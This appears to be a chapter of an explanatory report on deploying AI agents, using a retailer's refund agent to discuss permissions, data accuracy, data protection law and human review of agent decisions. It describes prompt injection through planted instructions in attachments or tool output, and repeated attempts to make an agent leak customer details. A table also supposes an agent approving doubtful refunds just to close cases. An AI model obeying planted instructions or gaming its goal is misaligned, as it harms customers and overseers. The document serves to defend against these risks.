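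The refund agent could make a similar mistake that involves no money. A man writes that he is returning a parcel for his former partner and needs to confirm the address on her order. He has no right to see her record, but the agent can open it because it has access to all customer records. If it gives him the address, the log will show an agent reading a record it was allowed to read. To prevent this, the system has to check the rights of the person the agent is acting for as well as the agent's own. For example, a token limited to the man's own case would not give the agent access to her order.

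Prompt injection is another way to misuse the agent's rights. An attacker can plant instructions in an attachment, a web page or the output of another tool, without talking to the agent directly. A language model receives its deployer's instructions and the material it is working on as one body of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. An attacker without a password to the payment system may therefore be able to use it through an agent that has access.

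The retailer should tell the agent never to reveal one customer's details to another, but the model has to interpret that instruction along with everything else it reads. Suppose the agent follows the instruction 999 times out of 1,000 when someone tries to get around it. If each attempt were independent, a person who sent 1,000 messages would have a 63 percent chance of obtaining another customer's details at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). Real attackers may do better, since they can learn from each refusal and reuse any wording that works.

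By contrast, a limit in the payment system holds whatever the message contains, because the payment system does not process the message. It also works when the agent has simply misread a request, without any attacker involved. Better models will probably resist manipulation more often, but the retailer would struggle to establish how often. Even 30,000 clean cases from ordinary customers would reveal little about how well a model resists a determined attacker trying new tricks.

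Outside limits need upkeep too. NIST warns that an agent with tightly restricted rights may still exploit a weakness in the software around it or find and use a forgotten credential. The retailer therefore has to find and cancel old keys in all its systems, including systems unrelated to refunds. Access control also limits only the damage from a bad decision and doesn't improve the decision itself. It can't establish whether a lamp is broken, so a customer who bought one and lies about its condition can get a refund that complies with every limit in the table above.

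### Should agents do only low-risk work?

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published guidance that would keep many agents away from payments altogether. The guidance sorts the risks of agents into five categories, illustrated here with the refund agent.

| Category | What can go wrong | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has too many rights, or someone impersonates it | A thief uses its key to pay himself |
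| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure from the start | The agent can still pay after finance has withdrawn permission |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker manipulates it | It refunds doubtful claims in order to close cases quickly |
| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | Wrong return reasons lead a second agent to stop ordering a good product |
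| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Partial logs in four systems do not explain why a stranger received $60 |

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency.

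Many organisations have already gone further. According to The Stack, Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors in February 2026 that the company was deploying agents to pay and reconcile invoices. Agents at DBS Bank help prepare credit memos, and some insurers use them when approving treatment, though people remain closely involved in both cases. NIST, which did not co-write the guidance, proposes in a concept paper to study agents that take security actions or deploy software. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that the security work carries elevated risk.

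This does not prove that the agencies are too cautious. Companies announce their deployments more readily than their losses, and nobody has published a reliable rate of serious incidents for agents that handle payments. Alphabet can also afford controls that a retailer may not have. On the other hand, the agencies wrote partly for critical infrastructure and defence, where a mistake can do far more harm than a wrongly issued refund.

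Their guidance is also less absolute than that one sentence. It recommends temporary credentials and prior human approval for high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. It also describes a gradual rollout in which an agent gains access and autonomy as evaluations justify it.

How risky a task is depends partly on the agent's permissions. A refund agent that can pay any card any amount is a serious risk at 10,000 cases a week. One that can only return a customer's own money to the card it came from is a much smaller risk, although it can still make many wrong refunds in a row. The "non-sensitive" requirement is harder to meet, because every refund involves a name, an address and a payment, and a strict reading would rule out most customer service agents. The advice works best as a starting point. A retailer that cannot yet give its agent a separate identity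 or confine it to one case should keep it drafting refunds for clerks. Once the retailer can do both, it can reasonably let the agent pay small refunds if it can also catch and reverse mistakes.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has not yet issued a finished guide to agent identity. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products, published the concept paper in February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a 10 November talk by Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the paper. The entry still listed the demonstration project as "planned".

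Some related work is further along. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, which apply to agents' tokens as well as people's. A post on the design of identity systems for agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now offers a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and NIST is still taking feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's new term for AI.)

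There is already considerable agreement on the basics. A separate NIST inquiry into agent security drew filings from companies such as Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found broad support in them for giving agents unique credentials and narrow authority, with a means of instant revocation. SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front line of enterprise security* (2026) reports similar recommendations from speakers at an event held by SailPoint, an identity software company. Several of these companies sell the products that such measures require, but the six cyber agencies, which do not sell them, recommend much the same.

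The retailer therefore has little reason to delay replacing shared passwords and permanent keys. However, Booth and colleagues limit NIST's first project to agents that an enterprise can control, and leave out those that arrive from untrusted outside sources. Customers may soon send their own agents to ask for refunds, perhaps using the customer's password. The retailer would then have to work out whether it is dealing with the customer, her agent, or someone who has taken over that agent.

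## What data does an agent need, and what may it lawfully do with it?

Access limits determine which records the refund agent can open, but not whether those records are correct or whether the retailer may lawfully use them. The two questions overlap because data protection law requires personal data to be accurate.

### How live data differs from pilot data

Many pilots run on an extract, a copy of the data that someone has cleaned for the trial. The cleaning removes problems that return in production. For example, a shopper who ordered as a guest and later opened an account may have two customer records, and a new address saved in one does not reach the other. Whoever prepares the extract would probably merge the two records.

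Other problems disappear from an extract because it is old. In live work, the warehouse might upload its scans of returned parcels once a night, so a parcel that arrived in the morning looks missing until the next day. An extract of last month's data wouldn't show this gap, because the late scans would already be in it.

Departments also use the same word differently. Customer service may call an order "refunded" once a clerk has approved the refund, while finance waits until the money has left the account. Staff follow unwritten exceptions too, such as accepting a late return when the shop sent the wrong colour. The clerk in the pilot would have applied these exceptions when checking the agent's drafts, so some of the 30 "errors" may have been correct under the written policy.

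According to McKinsey's *Building the foundations for agentic AI at scale*, eight in ten companies cite data limitations as an obstacle to scaling agents. The figure is only a rough guide, because McKinsey does not give the survey's sample or date in the text of the article. The companies' explanation may also be wrong, since a manager may find it easier to blame the data than a badly chosen project.

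Tottenham Hotspur spent two years on data work before launching its support agent, but nobody can tell how the agent would have performed without that work. A retailer whose agent needs only a dozen facts for each refund should not need two years.

### One refund with two delivery dates

Suppose the retailer accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, and a customer asks on 5 April to return an unopened $60 lamp. The order database gives the delivery date as 3 March, 33 days before the request. The carrier's tracking system gives 9 March, 27 days before the request.

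The two dates record different events. The carrier first tried to deliver the lamp on 3 March, found nobody at home, and handed it over at the depot six days later. The order database stores the first attempt as the delivery date because the warehouse uses that field to check whether the carrier arrives on time.

A clerk may well notice. The customer mentions that she collected the lamp from the depot, and the clerk remembers that the order database is unreliable for depot parcels. He looks up the tracking number, sees 9 March and approves the refund. He probably doesn't write down why, so the next person to automate the process won't find the rule.

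The agent can read only the order database, so it has no second date to compare. It calculates that the request is three days late and sends a polite refusal. Connecting it to the tracking system would solve only part of the problem, because neither record shows which date the returns policy refers to. The agent might ask, or it might use the date that looks more official.

Wrong refusals are also harder to detect than wrong payments, because no money moves, the accounts balance, and many customers will believe the shop. If 1 percent of requests had this problem, the agent would wrongly refuse 100 customers a week.

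### Making data fit to act on

The retailer can start by naming an authoritative source for each fact that a refund depends on.

| Fact | Authoritative source (illustrative) | Check before the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery date | The carrier's record of the handover | The carrier has marked the delivery as complete |
| Amount paid and any earlier refund | The payment system | The agent reads the record again just before paying |
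| Arrival of the returned item | The warehouse's scan | The last upload is less than a day old |
| Returns policy | A dated text approved by the head of customer service | The version matches the date of the order |

An authoritative source can still be wrong, as when a driver marks a parcel as delivered after leaving it at the wrong house. But the retailer has decided in advance which record to act on, and staff know where to correct a mistake. The delivery date in this table also requires a new connection, so the agent's owner and the carrier would have to agree on read-only access to the tracking record for the parcel in question.

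McKinsey recommends a "semantic layer" of shared, machine-readable definitions between the raw data and the agents. Without one, it argues, agents may act on conflicting interpretations of the same data. Building this layer can become a big project for a large company with many agents, but a short list of definitions may be enough for one refund agent. McKinsey advises starting with a few valuable workflows and improving existing systems instead of rebuilding everything.

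Freshness checks are necessary because a fact can change between the time the agent reads it and the time it acts. While the agent is replying to a customer, a clerk on the telephone may refund that customer's order. To prevent a double payment, the payment system can give each record a version number that changes with every edit. The agent sends the number it read along with its refund request, and the system rejects the request if the number has changed. For data that arrives in batches, such as warehouse scans, software can check the time of the last upload and make the agent wait if that upload is too old.

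The business rules need to be just as exact. In the returns policy, "delivery" could be defined as "the day the carrier handed the parcel to the customer or to someone at the address". Finding the exceptions that nobody wrote down is harder. The retailer could compare several hundred past decisions with the written policy and ask clerks about each mismatch. Some will be mistakes, or habits that the head of customer service wants to end, and the rest should go into the policy. Once a rule is exact, ordinary code can apply it without a language model, for example by counting the days since delivery.

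The retailer should also record which data each decision used. For the refused lamp, the record would show the date 3 March, its source (the order database), when the agent read it and which version of the policy applied. When somebody discovers what that database field really means, the retailer can find every refusal that relied on it and write to those customers. Without the record, it would have to reopen every refusal. McKinsey wants companies to apply the same standards to data that agents write, because other people and systems will use it.

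Finally, the agent should refuse to act when its sources conflict and the conflict changes the outcome. If the customer had written on 20 March, the request would have been in time by either date, and the agent could have paid. On 5 April the two dates lead to different answers, so software should stop the case and pass it to a clerk. If the dates differ in 4 percent of cases but matter in only 1 percent, clerks receive 100 cases a week under this test instead of 400. Once the retailer decides that the carrier's date counts, these cases no longer need a clerk either, and each new type of conflict that reaches a clerk can lead to another written rule.

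### How data protection law applies to agents

Almost everything the refund agent reads is personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of such data, and the UK has its own version, the UK GDPR.

Neither EU nor UK data protection law has separate rules for agents. *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (CIANum and CNIL, 2026), a joint note by France's advisory council on AI and its data protection regulator, concludes that agents remain fully subject to the GDPR but strain several of its principles. *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), a report on online advertising by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), finds that language models and agents do not create new data protection requirements in that field. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes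 the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

Regulators are still working out the details. The French note is exploratory and does not set definitive expectations (Inside Global Tech, *Agentic AI*). The ICO's call for evidence on agents, which closed on 20 November 2026, contained 30 requests (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). The answers will feed into guidance and a statutory code.

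The law is already clear that personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on agents, notes that UK law defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". A field labelled "delivered" that holds the date of a failed attempt is arguably misleading once the retailer uses it to refuse a refund.

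**Purpose limitation** means that an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not reuse it in ways incompatible with those purposes. With fixed automation, the retailer can check compliance in advance because a programmer has listed every field the software reads. An agent chooses what to read as it works. To judge whether a lamp really arrived broken, it might search the customer's old emails and find complaints about other products. The retailer kept those emails to deal with the complaints, and the customer would hardly expect it to use them to judge her honesty.

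The ICO warns that organisations may define their purposes too broadly to cover everything an agent might do. "Improving customer service" would cover almost anything, whereas "settling refund requests" is specific enough for the retailer to check whether a tool call serves it. If the retailer also wants to search refund histories for fraud, it should first assess whether that use is compatible with its original purpose for collecting them. The call for evidence asks companies for real examples of such assessments.

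**Data minimisation** means that personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. The ICO says organisations should not give agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future", and compares this restriction to least privilege. Some people it consulted objected that too little access would severely limit what agents can do, and others wanted agents to have more context from the start. The restriction is much harder to apply to a personal assistant, whose tasks nobody can list in advance, than to a refund agent.

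The data must also be adequate, so minimisation does not justify withholding what the agent needs. If the retailer withheld the carrier's date to protect privacy, it would be deciding refunds on too little information. It can let the agent read the tracking record for one parcel without giving it access to the customer's whole delivery history.

Customers often volunteer more information than the retailer needs. If a customer explains that she returned a lamp late because she was in hospital, she has given the agent health data, a "special category" of data with stricter rules. The ICO warns that agents may use or infer such data even when their purpose does not require it. The organisation then needs a specific legal condition for using the data, or technical measures to restrict the agent. The retailer could have a clerk decide such cases and record only "late return accepted".

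### Outside tools and the agent's memory

In data protection law, the controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The retailer is the controller of the personal data used in its refunds, and a vendor that runs the agent for it would normally be a processor. If the vendor also used customers' messages to train its own models, it would probably be a controller for that use, because the purpose would be its own.

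These roles become harder to assign when an agent can choose its tools. Suppose a customer writes in Polish and the agent sends her message, which includes her name and address, to a free translation website. The retailer has passed her personal data to a company with which it has no contract. Iglesias reports in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* that Spain's regulator wants controllers to analyse roles carefully in such arrangements, and to design and document data flows. In practice, the retailer should approve each outside service before the agent can call it, and remove details that the service does not need. The ICO tells organisations in advertising to get evidence from suppliers about their data sources, purposes and controls rather than rely on contracts alone, and a retailer would be wise to do the same.

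CIANum and CNIL distinguish an agent's context from its memory. The context contains the messages, instructions and tool results for the current task, and the system deletes it when the task ends. Memory persists from one task to the next, and an agent can add to it automatically. In a system with several agents, each may have its own memory, so it can be hard to tell where a piece of information is still stored. CIANum and CNIL point out that a user who deletes a sensitive file may not be able to know whether the agents have kept its contents.

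A mistake stored in an agent's memory can cause many more. Suppose the refund agent confuses two customers with the same name and stores a note wrongly saying that one of them often claims for broken goods. It may then treat her later requests as suspect. Correcting her customer record would not remove the note.

CIANum and CNIL recommend giving each agent a separate memory and dividing that memory by type of use. They also suggest limiting its size, making entries expire automatically and comparing the memories of different agents for consistency. The refund agent could do without any memory of customers, because it can look up each fact in the authoritative source. Anything general it learns about the work, such as the fact that depot parcels have two delivery dates, belongs in the written rules, where the agent's owner can check it.

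People also have the right to ask for a copy of their data, have mistakes corrected and, in many cases, have the data deleted. To comply, the retailer needs a list of every place where the agent's work leaves personal data, including logs, the vendor's servers and outside services. If the retailer concludes that the agent is likely to create a high risk for people, it must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of those risks and how to reduce them.

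### Decisions made without a person

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR restricts decisions that software makes on its own and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires them, the law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an 825 million euro fine for Uber.

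The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. A company must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, get a human to intervene, and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use special category data. In mid-November, the ICO was still describing its guidance on the new rules as forthcoming.

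Whether these rules cover a refund depends partly on the outcome. A customer who gets the money she asked for has little to contest. Refusing money that her contract entitles her to arguably has a legal effect, even if only $60 is at stake, because neither law sets a minimum amount. The effect would be easier to call significant if the agent marked her as a suspected fraudster and closed her account. According to Wiggin's *Automated decision making*, the ICO proposes a broad meaning for "decision", so steps before the final payment or refusal may also count.

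The UK statute treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Writing the agent's instructions beforehand or auditing a sample of refunds a month later would probably not count as meaningful involvement. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

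EU law is similar on this point. CIANum and CNIL cite a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on credit scores from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. They take it to mean that human involvement must be real and influence the final decision, so formal approval alone is not enough.

A clerk who had to approve 10,000 drafts in a 40-hour week would have about 14 seconds for each, too little time to look up a tracking number. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The retailer could reduce its legal exposure by letting the agent approve refunds on its own but sending every proposed refusal to a clerk who has the time, information and authority to overturn it.

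### Keeping full logs and little personal data

Accountability and data minimisation conflict. CIANum and CNIL want users to be able to see, for each task, which personal data the system used, which agents and outside services took part, and in what order, but in the same note they ask for short retention and limited memory. Rijo reports that the UK call for evidence also covers tamper-evident logs and audit trails. If the retailer logged everything, it would create a second copy of its customers' messages, addresses and purchases.

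The retailer can reduce the conflict by logging only the few values that decided the case and references to the rest. For the refused lamp, the log needs a case number, the delivery date and its source, the time, and the version of the policy, but not the customer's name, address or message. The log should include the delivery date itself because a link to the order database would no longer explain the refusal if somebody later corrected the date from 3 March to 9 March.

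Deletion is harder to reconcile with a log that nobody can secretly alter. In one common design, each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing or removing an entry breaks the chain, even if the purpose is to delete a customer's data. The retailer can avoid this by keeping her personal details in a separate database and referring to her in the log only by a random case number. It can then delete the details without breaking the chain, and the case number will no longer lead to her, provided that the remaining data does not identify her in some other way.

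The retailer still has to decide how long to keep the details. The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs probably does not apply to the refund agent. If most complaints arrive within 90 days, the retailer could delete customers' messages after that and keep the case numbers, the link to each customer and the values that decided each case for longer, in case of legal claims. At 10,000 cases a week, someone who broke into the database would find messages from about 129,000 cases, compared with 520,000 if the retailer kept them for a year. After deleting the messages, the retailer could still trace customers it had wrongly refused, but it could no longer read what they had written.

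## Which of an agent's decisions should a person review?

The refund agent can stay within its permissions, read accurate records and still misjudge a case, so a person should review some of its decisions. The retailer needs an oversight policy, a rule for which of the agent's actions or results go to a person and when. Escalation means passing a case from the agent to a person for a decision.

### Four forms of review

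The retailer could have people approve every refund, as it did in the pilot. It could instead have them review only selected cases, check a sample afterwards, or watch the agent work and interrupt it if needed. For illustration, the table uses assumed figures of four minutes to check a case and a 35-hour working week for each reviewer.

| Form of review | Weekly cost | Delay | Errors it can still prevent |
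|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before every action | 667 hours, or 19 reviewers | Every customer waits for a clerk | Any error that the clerk notices |
| Review of selected cases (here 30 percent) | 200 hours, or nearly six reviewers | Only customers in those cases wait | Errors in the selected cases |
| Sampling afterwards (here 500 cases) | 33 hours, or about one reviewer | None | Later errors with the same cause |
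| Live supervision, day and night | 168 hours, or nearly five reviewers | None, unless the supervisor interrupts | The rest of a run of errors, but rarely the first |

A person supervising the agent live sees about one new case a minute. A proper check takes four minutes, so she can check only a quarter of the cases, and the agent has usually paid the refund by the time she finishes. But she might notice six refunds in a row going to the same card and stop the agent before the seventh.

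Sampling is mainly useful for stopping repeated errors, since it finds them only after they have happened, though the retailer can still repair some of them. If the agent wrongly refuses 100 depot parcels a week, a random sample of 500 cases will contain about five of them, which may be enough for a clerk to spot the pattern. A fault that affects five customers a week would turn up in the sample only about once a month. The sample also includes cases that the agent did not escalate, so the retailer can learn what its escalation rule misses.

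Most organisations will need a mixture of oversight methods. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115. The practitioners set limits in advance, followed the work as it happened or reviewed it afterwards. They adjusted their scrutiny to the importance of the task, the time they had, their trust in the agent and the consequences of an action.

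### The workload of escalating 30 percent

Suppose the retailer escalates 30 percent of its cases, or 3,000 a week. At four minutes each, reviewing them would take 200 hours a week, the work of nearly six full-time reviewers. The real number would be higher, because this leaves no time for breaks, training or holidays.

Suppose also that the 3,000 cases contain 800 of the agent's 1,000 errors. The other 200 errors go through without review. If the reviewers leave 5 percent of the escalated cases wrong, that adds 150 errors, for a total of 350. If they correct only half of the 800 and introduce no new errors, 600 remain. The payroll is the same either way, but preventing each error takes about 18 minutes of review in the first scenario and 30 in the second.

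These results depend on picking the right cases. If the retailer chose 3,000 cases at random, they would contain about 300 errors, and even perfect reviewers would leave about 700 uncorrected.

Reviewing every case might not help either. The agent gets 2.9 percent of the 7,000 unescalated cases wrong. If the reviewers' error rate on these cases were also 5 percent, total errors would rise from 350 to 500. Reviewers would probably do better on easy cases, but the retailer would have to pay for 19 reviewers to correct at most 200 errors.

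### How READY chooses a policy

*READY or Not*, a September 2026 paper by researchers at Scale AI, shows how to calculate the cheapest oversight policy that reaches a required level of reliability. Reliability here means the share of cases that the agent and its reviewers together get right, which is narrower than consistent behaviour over time.

If an agent states its confidence in each answer, a simple policy accepts the answers above a threshold and escalates the rest. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then:

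Reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases that go through without review, a is the share of unreviewed cases that the agent gets right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. For the refund agent, c is 0.7, a is 6,800/7,000 and h is 0.95, so 96.5 percent of all cases end up right, which matches the 350 remaining errors.

The total cost is the cost of running the agent on every case plus the cost of reviewing some of them. If, for example, a clerk costs $24 an hour, a four-minute review costs $1.60, eight times the 20 cents of tokens the agent uses per case. As long as these costs are fixed, the cheapest policy is the one that meets the target while sending the fewest cases to a reviewer.

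A threshold can look good by luck, so the researchers choose it and test it on different cases. They run the agent on cases with known answers, use half of them to choose a threshold, and apply that threshold unchanged to the other half. The policy qualifies only if the lower 95 percent confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target. If it fails, nobody may adjust it and retest it on the same cases, because they would no longer be a fair test.

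The researchers tested this on clinical audits, in which an agent searches a patient's records to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Sixteen agent systems each worked through 750 cases, half for choosing the threshold and half for testing it. The target was 76 percent, but the researchers chose thresholds that reached 81 percent on the first half, to allow for chance. Across a range of targets, 95 percent of policies with this margin met the target, compared with 46 percent without it.

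| System | Accuracy without review | Cases sent to review | Result at the 76% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | Qualified |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | Qualified |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | Qualified |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | Failed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | Qualified only because people reviewed every case |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review. At 10,000 cases a week and four minutes per review, that would add 64 hours of work a week. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. Given one right answer and one wrong one, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for GPT-5.4 and 50 percent for guessing.

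An agent that can detect when it may be wrong sends its errors to people who can fix them. Suppose the retailer's reviewers corrected every error sent to them, so that only the 200 unescalated errors got through. To match that result, an agent that escalated 30 percent of its cases at random could make at most 286 errors. It would have to be 97 percent accurate, compared with the refund agent's 90 percent.

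Confidence scores also have to be fine-grained enough to set a useful review threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, and on the first half of the cases it reached the target only if a person reviewed every case. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to which decisions were right. Yet a person had to review 61.9 percent of Qwen's cases and only 33.9 percent of MiniMax's, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points.

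The 76 percent target is very low. It would leave the retailer with 2,400 wrong refunds a week, more than the agent produces without review. The researchers could not have set the target much higher, because they assumed that reviewers would get 90 percent of cases right, so no policy could exceed 90 percent. Even at a target of 85 percent, every system needed people to review more than 90 percent of cases.

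No clinicians reviewed the escalated cases, so the 90 percent is an assumption, and the results are sensitive to it. If reviewers were right 80 percent of the time, people would need to review 41.6 percent of Sonnet 5's cases and 68.8 percent of GPT-5.4's. The study also covers only one kind of work, and stronger models have since appeared. Scale AI sells data and evaluation services, so it gains if companies decide they need more than a benchmark score. But it has made the framework open, so a deployer can repeat the test on its own cases.

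The audit study also counted every error equally, although the framework allows a separate limit on severe ones. The retailer should consider the stakes as well as the agent's confidence. A $600 refund with a 5 percent chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $30, compared with $8 for a $20 refund with a 40 percent chance.

Simple rules can help too. The researchers tested adding a rule to their threshold that sent every "indeterminate" verdict to a person. The added rule reduced the average share of cases needing review from 53.0 percent to 48.9 percent, because those verdicts were often wrong. The researchers had expected it to waste reviewers' time. The retailer could likewise keep its fixed rules for conflicting records, suspected fraud and proposed refusals, and use confidence to choose which of the remaining cases a person should review.

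### How many errors do reviewers notice?

The retailer's reviewers would have to correct at least 650 of the 800 errors, or 81 percent, to leave no more than 150 of the 3,000 escalated cases wrong. This is difficult because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias) and lose attention when they answer many similar requests (approval fatigue).

Most people in an experiment with coding agents approved an obviously dangerous action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

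If the retailer's reviewers caught errors at the testers' rate, 891 of the agent's 1,000 errors would remain. The reviewers would probably do better, because the testers worked in a test environment with no real project at stake. More than one in four of the escalated refunds also contain errors, so reviewers would have more reason to stay alert. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result.

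People catch visible failures more easily than silent ones. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code that failed its checks, or faulty code that passed them. Participants readily noticed the failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. A wrong refund resembles a silent defect because the payment goes through normally.

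Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced reviewers. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

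Other studies find a much smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing AI advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 percent), while correct advice led them to fix a wrong one in 29. A review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own work, and stronger among paid online participants who had little reason to care about the answer.

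People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. A clerk who has seen the agent make an embarrassing mistake may start to overrule correct refund decisions, and those new errors count towards the 5 percent that reviewers leave wrong.

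The retailer therefore has to measure its own clerks' success rate as reviewers, because the results of these studies vary so much with the task, the reviewer and the display. Many of the studies also use artificial checking tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out about oversight research in general.

### What helps reviewers

Asking people less often to reduce fatigue does not always improve protection. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

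| Who decided | Average requests per person | Share of the excess actions that were blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved or denied every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person set standing rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The standing rules could allow a type of action, forbid it or require the agent to ask each time. Participants chose to be asked in 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel already protected. The result is weaker because Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after the random assignment. Some people may also have welcomed an action they hadn't requested, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everyone approved.

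It may be better to ask a person to approve whole decisions than individual actions. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. A plan contains more to disagree with, so the gap doesn't prove that users read plans more carefully. But a person can judge a plan against what they want, which is harder to do with a raw command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval requests in live products show just that, on a single line. A refund clerk should likewise see one request per case, not one per tool call.

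Unclear requests also encourage people to stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not explain what the command would do. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. For example, a clerk's approval of 40 refunds to new cards is not a reason to skip review of the next one.

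Giving reviewers **evidence with each request** has better support. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows the agent built the file from raw invoices.

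Each participant used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

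Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising them added 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this gain is uncertain, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. Reviewers also became more likely to refuse legitimate actions. At the rates for the best display, the retailer's reviewers would stop about 606 of the 800 errors but also refuse around 312 of the 2,200 correct drafts. Reviewers should therefore be able to ask a question or look something up before they refuse a draft.

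For a refund, the display could show the customer's request, the rule that applies, the amount, and the card that would receive the money. It should take these details directly from the systems that hold them, not from the agent's description. If the card differs from the one that paid for the order, the display should show a warning above the approval button. The clerk in the $60 lamp case would then have seen that the money was going to a stranger's card.

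A clearer display can also make people overconfident. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, developed a new display of an agent's work through three studies with 12 people each. In the last study, participants found errors faster with the new display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The retailer should therefore show clerks the facts they need to check rather than a persuasive story about how the agent reached its decision.

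Correcting a draft should be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. If clerks can approve a refund with one click but have to fill in a form to change it, tired clerks will approve more refunds that should have been changed.

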